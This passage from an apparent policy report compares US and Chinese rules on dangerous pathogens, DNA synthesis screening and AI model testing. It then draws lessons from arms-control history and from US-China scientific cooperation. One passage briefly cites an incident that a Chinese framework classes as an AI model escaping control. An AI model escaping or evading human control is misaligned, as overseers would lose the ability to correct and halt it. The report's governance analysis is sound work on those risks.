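Most American rules on dangerous biology apply to particular pathogens, particular experiments or federally funded research. The strictest are the select agent regulations, which cover several dozen of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Any laboratory that holds one, public or private, must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, and the FBI vets the people with access.

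Executive Order 14292, which Trump signed in May 2025, uses federal funding to restrict dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make an infectious agent or toxin significantly more harmful. The order paused federal funding for such work until officials had written a new policy, and ended it for work in "countries of concern", giving China as the example. Institutions that take federal life-science grants must accept the terms, and violators can lose that funding for up to five years. For research without federal money, the order only asked officials for a strategy.

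Synthesis screening in the United States also depends on grants. A 2024 framework required federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Executive Order 14292 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but the deadline passed in August 2025 without a new version. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would legally require the suppliers themselves to screen.

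Federal testing of AI models is voluntary. Apart from the NSA's cyber tests, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works with developers to assess national security risks, including biological and chemical ones. California and New York have gone further by passing laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). California's law requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons. In June 2026, members of Congress released a bipartisan draft bill that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws.

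### Chinese rules

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, covers research regardless of who funds it. High-risk and medium-risk biotechnology projects need approval or an official filing, and only organisations established in China may carry them out. Experiments on highly pathogenic microbes need permission from health or agriculture authorities. Buyers of listed equipment and special biological agents must register their purchases, and individuals may not own these items. Whether these purchase and ownership rules cover DNA orders depends on what ministries put on the list.

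China's ethics rules, which took effect in December 2023, require institutions doing sensitive work in the life sciences, medicine or AI to set up review committees. Projects on a short list also need a second review by outside experts. The list includes some work on new synthetic species and some highly autonomous decision systems, so the rules are among the few in either country that cover biology and AI together.

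The main binding text for AI services is the CAC's 2023 interim measures on generative AI. Companies whose public chatbots could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover most laboratory tools.

Much of the rest is guidance. GB/T 45654, a national standard translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect in November 2025. The "T" in its number means that it is recommended, not compulsory. TC260's frameworks are not binding either, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the second might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen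 Yuheng describes the third as a benchmark that regulators may use when overseeing companies. Chinese companies therefore have reason to follow it, but foreign governments have no way to know how strictly regulators apply it.

The CAC has favoured yearly updates of this kind over new binding law, according to Geopolitechs' article on the second version, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. That may be changing. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines asking developers of AI agents to improve at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour. In November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

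### The rules side by side

The table sorts the main rules by the point where they apply. Each entry begins with the kind of rule and ends with the body that enforces it, if there is one.

| Point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogens | Law: select agent registration (CDC, Department of Agriculture) | Law: approval of laboratories and experiments (health and agriculture authorities) |
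| Risky experiments | Funding condition: Executive Order 14292 (agencies that award grants) | Law: Biosecurity Law approval or filing (ministries); ethics review (institutions, science ministry) |
| DNA orders | Funding condition: 2024 screening framework, under revision (agencies that award grants). Proposal: Senate bill on suppliers | Law: registration of listed equipment and biological agents (ministries) |
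| Model testing | Voluntary: NSA cyber tests; CAISI assessments | Law: security assessment of public chatbots (CAC). Voluntary standard: GB/T 45654 |
| Developers' safety plans and incident reports | State law: California (state attorney general). Proposal: federal draft | Voluntary: Framework 3.0. Proposal: standards promised in November 2026 |
| AI agents | Voluntary: NSA cyber tests, for the most capable | Guidelines: May 2026 (CAC and other agencies) |
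| Pathogen data for training | Proposal: tiered access (none) | No specific rule identified |

The last row needs explaining. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), by American and British researchers, proposes five levels of control for new data about pathogens. Most biological data would stay at level zero, with no restrictions. The top level would hold data on changes that make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity. Approved scientists could run their code on the most hazardous data inside a secure computing environment, but could not take the data away. The researchers assume that a model needs a particular kind of data to learn a particular dangerous skill, and acknowledge that the scheme would need revision if models can generalise from simpler data.

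Both governments already restrict the movement of human genetic data, partly to keep it from each other. Those rules would not stop someone from training a model on virus data.

### Could either country accept the other's approval?

Two countries can recognise each other's rules without making them identical. A regulator accepts a foreign certificate if it trusts that the foreign test measures the same thing and that someone enforces the result.

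The two countries' rules are most alike for pathogen laboratories. In both, a laboratory needs government permission to work with the most dangerous microbes, whoever pays for the work. A DNA supplier in one country could reasonably treat a permit from the other as one piece of evidence that a customer is legitimate. Wider recognition is not politically feasible for now, because Washington would have to accept that Chinese inspectors do their job. Current US policy assumes they do not, and Executive Order 14292 names China in the same sentence as countries without adequate oversight.

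The American framework for screening DNA orders gives Chinese suppliers a reason to screen if they want customers with federal grants. That could spread the American practice to China without any agreement between the two governments. It would not help with buyers who have no federal grant, and terrorists are unlikely to have one.

The two countries' model tests differ much more, even though both governments speak of assessing AI before release. The Chinese assessment for chatbots grew out of rules on online content, and political content is central to it. The NSA's tests concern hacking. A model could pass both without anyone checking whether it helps a novice rebuild a virus. CAISI's remit covers that question, but its voluntary assessments produce no certificate that a Chinese regulator could rely on.

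An open biological design tool like Evo 2 would face few binding checks in either country before its release. The American order covers models that are good at hacking. California's law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and even the largest biology-specific training runs are far smaller. China's generative AI measures exempt research that developers do not offer to the public, and applying the Biosecurity Law to a downloadable model would probably require a new interpretation of that law.

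Having almost no existing rules is an advantage for common standards, because governments find it hard to align rules that companies and agencies have already built their work around. But no agency in either country clearly has the job of writing such rules, so none has an obvious counterpart to talk to.

### "Security" and "controllable"

The official texts also use the same words with different meanings. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. English usually separates them, with safety meaning that a system does no harm and security meaning that nobody can attack or steal it. The White House memorandum defines "AI security" narrowly, as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. Under this definition, a working chatbot that gave a terrorist accurate advice on growing a virus would still be secure.

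The memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" is similarly narrow. It covers recovery from degraded performance or lost data, which arguably leaves out the Hugging Face intrusion, whereas TC260 lists that kind of escape among the risks of the model itself. The definitions apply only within the memorandum, so American officials can use a broader one for the incident channel, but they would need to tell the Chinese side which one they meant.

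"Controllable" is harder to define because in Chinese policy it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, as Arcesati explains in the DigiChina forum. TC260 accordingly lists foreign export controls, including American ones meant to restrain China's AI, as a supply-chain risk to AI security.

American policy has a version of the same idea. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, but it also states that no company or adversary should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Klare connects this to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had tried to limit military uses of its model. For both governments, then, control partly means that nobody else can shut the system down. If an international inspector could halt a dangerous model, the model would be under human control, as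 Xi asks, but either government might still regard it as outside its own control.

Xi's speech asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. In May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned more specifically that AI security should not become an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of talent. The fear has a basis, because Washington already limits Chinese access to chips and research on security grounds. For the same reason, Beijing could see an American proposal for managed access to biological tools as another export control, whatever its purpose.

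Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, and each side has published three reports on terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues. For scientific AI, officials could avoid some of the difficulty by leaving both words out of the operative part of a standard. They could instead name the ability that worries them, such as helping a novice produce a virus from its genetic sequence, and specify the test that measures it and the result at which a developer must restrict access.

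## What does the record of rivals governing dangerous technology show?

Rival governments have agreed to limit dangerous technology before. Most of these agreements covered weapons, but one of the most successful covered refrigerants. Agreements usually held when countries could detect each other's violations, or when staying out put a country at a disadvantage. The ban on biological weapons met neither condition, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. The table compares eight attempts.

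| Case | What prompted it | What the powers gave up | What others could observe | Who stayed outside | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The atomic bomb and fear of an arms race | Nothing, because they never agreed | Very little inside the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union and Poland abstained | Never adopted |
| Hotline, 1963 | Slow messages during the Cuban Missile Crisis | Almost nothing | Whether the line worked | Every other state, since it was bilateral | Yes |
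| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Radioactive fallout | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Debris and blasts, from a distance | France and China | Yes, but testing moved underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Fear that many more states would build bombs | Nuclear powers: the right to spread the weapons. Others: the weapons themselves | Declared nuclear material, through inspectors | India, Israel and Pakistan | Mostly; North Korea left and built a bomb |
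| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | India's nuclear test of 1974 | Some export sales | Members' export decisions | China until 2004; India and Pakistan still | Mostly, with an exemption for India |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Fear of germ warfare; an American decision to disarm | The United States: its weapons. The Soviet Union: nothing | Almost nothing | France and China until 1984 | No |
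| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | The end of the Cold War; Iraq's use of gas | Their whole declared stockpiles | Declared stocks and factories, through inspectors | Egypt, Israel and North Korea | Largely; Syria used gas after joining |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Damage to the ozone layer | Most ozone-destroying chemicals | Trade figures and air samples | China and India at first | Yes, despite some illegal production |

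### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations in June. An international authority would own or manage the atomic activities most dangerous to world security, and would license and inspect the rest. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would dispose of its bombs at the end of the process.

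Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then consider how to check compliance. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side appeared willing to change its position over the next six months. In December the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan by ten to none, with two abstentions, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet support.

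Each side had reason to object to the other's order of steps. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the American plan started with a survey of Soviet resources. Washington could have seen the results and then withdrawn, having given up almost nothing. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its secrecy about its research and its ore, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Gromyko's order was no fairer, because the United States, the only nuclear power, would have had to disarm in return for a promise.

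Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even with better diplomacy. Soviet leaders would have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to the state's survival. Many American officials also expected their monopoly to last for years and saw no hurry to trade it away. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, doubted that Soviet industry could match it. Two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and they were nearly right, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

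A country ahead in AI could make the same mistake about how long its lead will last. AI is also harder to govern than atomic energy in some ways, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge. Private companies develop most of it, and the science is widely known. An atomic authority could have tried to control uranium, but a biological design tool needs no comparably scarce material.

An earlier draft of the American plan, written largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, included a proposal that has held up better, which was to make the international authority a leading research body. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Oppenheimer's group feared that an agency devoted only to enforcement would not know enough to recognise new threats. Anyone who has to test frontier models faces the same difficulty.

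### What the test ban left out

Two agreements in 1963 required much less of the superpowers. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. Eight months later, their governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link. Neither had to give up weapons or admit inspectors. The hotline suggests that rivals can quickly create a channel for handling incidents, but it is no evidence that they will accept limits.

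The Partial Test Ban Treaty took eight years to negotiate. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific, and it exploded with almost twice the expected power. Fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Public alarm pushed governments towards a ban, but they could not agree on how to detect cheating, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*.

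Most of the difficulty was in identifying underground nuclear tests from abroad. A bomb that explodes in the open air scatters radioactive debris, and the wind carries some of it to other countries, where scientists can collect it. A deep underground explosion can trap the debris in the rock, so other countries may detect only a seismic wave, which earthquakes also produce.

An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction at once, while most earthquakes occur when blocks of rock slip past each other. Seismologists can look for these patterns in their recordings, but background noise can hide them when an event is small or far away. Someone then has to visit the site and look for evidence such as drilling equipment or radioactive gas.

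In 1958 experts from both sides met in Geneva and designed a monitoring network with 170 to 180 stations on land and ten on ships. They agreed that some suspicious events would still need inspection. New American tests then showed that the experts had been too optimistic about telling explosions from earthquakes, and that events below 4.75 on the Richter scale needed more research.

In the test ban talks, the Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States eventually said it could accept seven. Agreeing on five would not have settled the dispute, because the governments also disagreed about the size of the area to inspect, the inspectors' nationality and what would justify a visit. The Soviet Union regarded inspections as a form of espionage, according to *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*, an encyclopedia entry.

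They solved the problem by leaving underground tests out. In April 1959, Britain and the United States had already proposed a ban on atmospheric and underwater tests, and in August 1962 they offered a ban, without inspections, on tests everywhere except underground, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly took up the idea on 2 July 1963. Negotiators started work on 15 July and initialled a treaty ten days later.

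The *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963), reproduced by NTI, has no inspection clause, so governments rely on their own instruments to check compliance. A party may test underground as long as no radioactive debris crosses its borders, and it may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests.

The negotiators dealt with dual use by banning every nuclear explosion in the three environments, including peaceful ones, because they could not reliably tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test without further controls. This was acceptable because hardly anyone depended on peaceful nuclear explosions. A ban on every protein-design model would be just as easy to interpret, but it would stop a great deal of medical research.

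The treaty held, and 125 countries are now parties to it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. France and China refused to sign and continued testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes that both now observe the treaty's terms. The treaty reduced fallout, the part of the problem that both sides could monitor, but it did much less to slow the arms race. The superpowers moved their tests underground, and the Nuclear Museum quotes the State Department's judgement that the treaty had little practical effect on weapons development.

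The treaty followed an informal moratorium. From late 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only nuclear powers, stopped testing for almost three years without signing anything, and each announced its own conditions. This was close to what this discussion calls matching rules. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In May 1961 the Soviet government warned that French tests might force it to resume its own, and on 1 September it did. The United States followed two weeks later. The French tests may have been only an excuse, but they show how a third country can give a rival an excuse to end its restraint.

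### Rules for nuclear exporters

Washington and Moscow both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five states that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons. In return, they promised not to help others get them and to negotiate towards disarmament. Other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. This was a good bargain for the superpowers because other states made most of the concessions.

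The inspections are a useful precedent because nuclear technology is dual-use. The same kind of plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. Under the treaty, enrichment is legal and IAEA inspectors account for the material. West German officials worried that inspectors from the Soviet bloc would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw inspection as a way to convince Moscow that they were not building a bomb. Inspection was easier to accept because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's economy or army, whereas a company's AI systems may reveal much more.

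India, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union and five other exporters began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear sales. These meetings led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Each member applies the group's guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export laws.

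The Nuclear Suppliers Group is probably the best historical example of rivals adopting matching rules. It began with only seven supplier countries, and each had its own reason to fear the spread of nuclear weapons. Synthetic DNA has more suppliers, but a similar arrangement for screening their orders is plausible.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group also had weaknesses that such an arrangement might share. Iraq bought dual-use equipment for its secret nuclear weapons programme during the 1980s, but members agreed to control such equipment only in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered the programme. In 2008 members exempted India from one of their main conditions for nuclear exports, largely because the United States urged them to. Many developing countries have long seen the group as a cartel of rich exporters.

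### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention began in November 1969, when President Richard Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons for the United States. These weapons added little to the security of a country with nuclear weapons, and some scientists feared that American research would show poorer states how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand to deal with chemical weapons at the same time. The convention opened for signature in April 1972.

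The Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce or keep biological agents in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. Whether a culture or fermentation tank is legal therefore depends largely on what its owner intends to do with it. The convention created no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

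The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official sponsors, and within about two years it was expanding its weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Western governments understood the size of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

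Former Soviet scientists have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too. If they believed this, an inspection system might also have helped the United States, which had no convincing way to prove that it had stopped. Attempts since 1991 to add verification have failed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows that binding rules can cover a large dual-use industry. Members declared their stockpiles and destroyed them in front of inspectors, who also visit ordinary chemical factories. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023, bringing the total destroyed worldwide to more than 72,000 tonnes. Chemical companies helped design the inspections, partly to protect their trade secrets. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined.

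The Chemical Weapons Convention had favourable circumstances: by the early 1990s the two countries with the largest stocks wanted to get rid of their ageing weapons, and inspectors can count and weigh shells full of nerve gas. Smaller, hidden quantities are harder to find, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Any member may demand a surprise inspection of another, but none ever has.

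A biological agent can be grown from a vial, and a trained model can be copied onto a drive. Inspecting scientific AI is therefore more like inspecting for biological weapons than for chemical ones. Neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the Chemical Weapons Convention gives reason to think that a comprehensive ban on dangerous models would be easy to verify.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

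The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists warned of the danger in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed in the protocol to halve the production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

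By restricting trade with non-members, the protocol removed much of the incentive to stay out and take the business that members were giving up. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them and importing their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer customers and suppliers.

Penalties alone would have been hard on countries where few people yet owned a refrigerator, so developing countries got an extra ten years to comply. In 1990 the richer members also agreed to create a fund to pay the additional cost of converting factories. They set its budget at $160 million for the first three years and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Both had joined by the end of 1992.

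The plan also needed something to replace CFCs. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits from 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It expected to sell the substitutes. As these became cheaper and more widely available, governments strengthened the protocol from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out. They could speed up agreed cuts by a vote that bound every member, without a new treaty.

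The system later caught a serious violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Foreign scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, without entering a Chinese factory. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped sharply. China remained a member throughout.

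Parts of this design could carry over to scientific AI. Members could limit sales of synthetic DNA or access to sensitive datasets for laboratories in countries without screening rules, and richer states could pay for poorer ones to adopt such rules. A good hosted version of a biological design tool might serve as the substitute if it were cheap enough that few honest researchers needed to download the model.

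Trade limits like those on CFCs would be much weaker for the models themselves. Customs officers can inspect the tanks and refrigerators that carry CFCs, but a laboratory abroad can download an open-weight model in minutes. Secret training also releases no gas that scientists in Korea can measure.

### Helping a rival to be careful

Governments can restrain rivals through treaties, but they can also teach them how to avoid accidents. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) examines why the United States shared nuclear safety and security methods with some countries and withheld them from others. The best-known method is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

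Ding compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia after 1991, China and Pakistan. In the early 1960s, despite the hostility between the two countries, American officials told the Soviet Union the general idea behind coded locks and left Soviet engineers to build their own. In the 1990s American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together for years on protecting warheads and nuclear material, and shared far more detail.

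Nuclear cooperation with China went less well. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts that the two countries began cooperating on nuclear science soon after their political opening in the early 1970s. Their weapons laboratories began exchanges in the 1990s, but these collapsed at the end of the decade after American accusations that China had stolen warhead designs. The United States did not share its coded locks with China. Pakistan accepted American training and equipment after 2001, but some of its officials feared that an American lock would contain a hidden off switch.

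Ding attributes this largely to the complexity of the method. A government can share a simple method as a general idea, with little contact. A complex method depends on know-how that engineers learn by working together, so the two scientific communities have to trust each other. Sharing a complex method can also expose more secrets, since an engineer who explains a lock built deep inside a warhead has to explain something about the warhead.

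Four cases are too few to separate the effects of complexity from those of politics. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and friendly to Washington, which alone might explain the deeper cooperation. The Soviet case is more persuasive because the sharing happened during intense rivalry.

For scientific AI, the study suggests sorting safety methods by how much detail the recipient needs. Without revealing anything about their best models, American and Chinese officials could exchange a form for reporting incidents, or advice that DNA suppliers check customers as well as sequences. Tests for biological uplift are harder to share, partly because their questions may contain hazardous information.

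Some safety methods also make a technology more useful. A coded lock makes a warhead safer to move and deploy, and a technique that makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably can help an army as well as a hospital. Countries that share safety methods may therefore also share some capability, and how much depends on the method.

The more complex exchanges would need working relationships that are now scarce. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has derailed official US-China engagement on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries still met in July 2026 at a centre outside Beijing that their governments had jointly opened ten years earlier.

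### Do treaties only record what states already intended?

The eight cases are not a fair sample of attempts at cooperation. Historians write more about treaties than about talks that led nowhere, and governments rarely spend years negotiating something they expect to fail. The United States and the Soviet Union tried several times from 1978 to limit weapons against satellites. This less famous failure may be a closer parallel to scientific AI, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans refused, and in the 1980s they decided that inspections would expose too much about their other satellites.

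In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raise a more basic objection about the successes. They accept that states usually keep their agreements, but argue that this may be because states choose easy ones. They compare states to a school orchestra that rehearses less and still makes few mistakes. The orchestra may have switched to simpler music, so its few mistakes don't show that rehearsals are useless.

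Downs and colleagues measure an agreement's difficulty by its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements offer larger rewards for cheating and therefore need stronger enforcement. In their example, two countries each start with a tariff of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% tariff cut, but even the threat of endless retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the link between depth and enforcement does not require those particular numbers.

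Arms control gives the argument some support. An American-Soviet agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number already built or under construction. A second, signed in 1979, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. Downs and colleagues also see the Montreal Protocol as shallow, citing research suggesting that countries were already prepared to make the early cuts in CFCs.

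The objection fits the first version of the protocol better than the later ones. Its members went from halving the main CFCs to eliminating them, and brought in China and India, which had not planned to give them up. Downs and colleagues quote the economist Scott Barrett's doubts about the protocol's early effect, but he later attributed much of its success to its trade restrictions. His later view supports their general point about enforcement, but the protocol's history also shows that a shallow agreement can become a deep one.

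Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some arms agreements achieved deep cuts with little enforcement. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons, and a later treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40%. They suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system explains these cuts better than the treaties do. But the Soviet Union signed the missile treaty in 1987, four years before it dissolved. Its leaders' goals had changed, and the treaty let them act on their new goals with less fear that the Americans would take advantage.

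The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argue instead that most violations come from vague rules, weak administration or changed circumstances, so consultation and technical help work better than punishment. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) describes a wider revival of research into whether law and institutions matter. The Chayes view fits a developing country that cannot afford new factories, but it does not explain Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program.

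An agreement can also be useful when it only commits governments to what they already want to do. Both superpowers were free to resume nuclear testing during their informal moratorium, and both did. By 1963 both may have been ready to stop testing in the atmosphere, and neither tested there again after signing the treaty. The comparison is imperfect because the Cuban crisis came between the moratorium and the treaty, but a written commitment probably made it harder for either government to change its mind. If Washington and Beijing both already want to keep dangerous DNA away from terrorists, writing that goal into a common standard could still make screening more consistent.

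Enforcement is often easier when a rule covers equipment rather than behaviour. Until 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, so that crews would no longer need to put water in the oil tanks and later pump it out. Port officials could check for the equipment and detain a ship that lacked it, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, according to research that Downs and colleagues cite. A rule requiring tamper-resistant screening in every benchtop DNA printer would work in much the same way, because an inspector could examine the machine without knowing what its owner intended.

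## How has scientific cooperation between the United States and China fared?

American and Chinese scientists increasingly worked together for about 40 years, but joint work has become harder since 2018. The two governments still have a science agreement, though it covers less than it used to, and in 2026 American agencies barred many of the scientists they fund from working with Chinese institutions. Experts from both countries have still agreed on biosecurity principles and on a warning about a dangerous kind of synthetic organism, though neither text is binding.

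### The 1979 agreement

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. The United States wanted closer ties with China partly to counterbalance the Soviet Union, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). The agreement set general terms for joint work without obliging anyone to do research, and American and Chinese agencies added about 30 protocols and 40 further agreements on subjects from farming to nuclear safety.

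Supporters cite large benefits. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, by two specialists at the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the cooperation with a study that helped prevent millions of birth defects and with influenza surveillance that improved the seasonal vaccine. Critics say China gained more. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents that came from projects under the agreement and brought no commercial benefit to the United States. China also reportedly withheld influenza strains that American vaccine makers needed.

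The governments usually renewed the agreement every five years, though a dispute over intellectual property interrupted renewals from 2016 to 2018. They let it lapse in August 2024, after two short extensions, and signed a five-year renewal that December. The new text is much narrower. It covers only work between the two governments, whereas the old one also encouraged cooperation between universities and covered the social sciences and humanities. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that the new text is also limited to basic research and excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies.

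American negotiators asked for most of the new safeguards. Under these, neither government should arbitrarily detain visiting scientists or stop them from leaving, and an annex covers sharing government data on equal terms. The renewal also strengthens the procedure for settling disputes. An American official quoted in 24 News HD's *US-China renew stalled scientific cooperation agreement* said the agreement has an exit clause in case one side does not comply. Several US government agencies now review each project.

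The US government's list of critical and emerging technologies includes both AI and biotechnology, so the agreement does not cover jointly building a biological design tool. Whether it covers jointly testing one is less clear, because a safety test may not count as "development". The agreement's limit to government work is another difficulty, since companies make most frontier models. *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a commentary on the Chinese intellectual property law blog China IPR, criticises the exclusion of the private sector and calls the result "a narrow and weak bridge", though better than none.

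The agreement runs until August 2029, but there is little public sign of research under it. In May 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described scientific ties as narrower but continuing, and its recent examples were mostly student exchanges, teaching seminars and unofficial talks. China's list of September summit outcomes, published by Xinhua, mentions two giant pandas but not the science agreement. Agencies may be cooperating quietly, but they may have less help than before, because press reports in April 2025 suggested that the State Department would close the office that handles such agreements.

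### From SARS to COVID-19

Cooperation on infectious disease grew quickly after severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which appeared in southern China in late 2002 and killed almost 800 people worldwide. Chinese officials were slow to report it. China then rebuilt its disease surveillance, partly with American help, and in 2005 the two health ministries set up a joint programme on emerging infections. Specialists from the American CDC worked in Beijing and helped train Chinese epidemiologists.

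This work proved useful in 2013, when a new bird flu, H7N9, began to infect people. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequences on the day the government announced the first human cases, so American scientists could start on a candidate vaccine before any samples reached them.

The United States cut its CDC staff in China before COVID-19 appeared. In March 2020 Reuters reported that the number had fallen from about 47 to 14 in roughly three years. An American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease control agency had left in July 2019, after learning that her post would end. The CDC denied that losing the post had hampered it, and nobody can know whether a larger team would have warned of the outbreak sooner. Chinese officials controlled the information that mattered most. Washington offered to send experts in early January 2020, but China admitted American specialists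 only in February, as part of a World Health Organization mission.

The first known outbreak of Covid-19 was in Wuhan in December 2019, and many of the early patients had links to a market that sold live wild animals. The Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses, partly with American money. In January 2020 a Shanghai laboratory published the first genome of the virus, although officials had told laboratories not to release such results. The authorities closed the laboratory the next day for "rectification". The American health department later asked the Wuhan institute for notebooks from research the department had helped to fund. It never received them, and in 2023 it barred the institute from federal funding for ten years.

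The origin of the virus is still disputed. Much of the published research favours an animal source at the market, but nobody has found an infected animal from there. By early 2025 the FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA leaned towards a research-related accident, with low or moderate confidence, while other American intelligence agencies leaned towards natural spread. A WHO advisory group found in June 2025 that most of the evidence supported an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not provided the information the group had requested. By then the White House had publicly endorsed the leak theory, and Beijing had suggested that the virus might have come from the United States.

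The missing notebooks damaged trust whichever theory of the outbreak's origin is right. If the institute had nothing to do with the outbreak, it gave up its best chance to prove it. If it was responsible, its American funder had a contractual right to the records but no way to get them. Any standard that relies on laboratory logs would need to specify in advance who keeps copies and where, because after an accident a government has strong reasons to withhold them.

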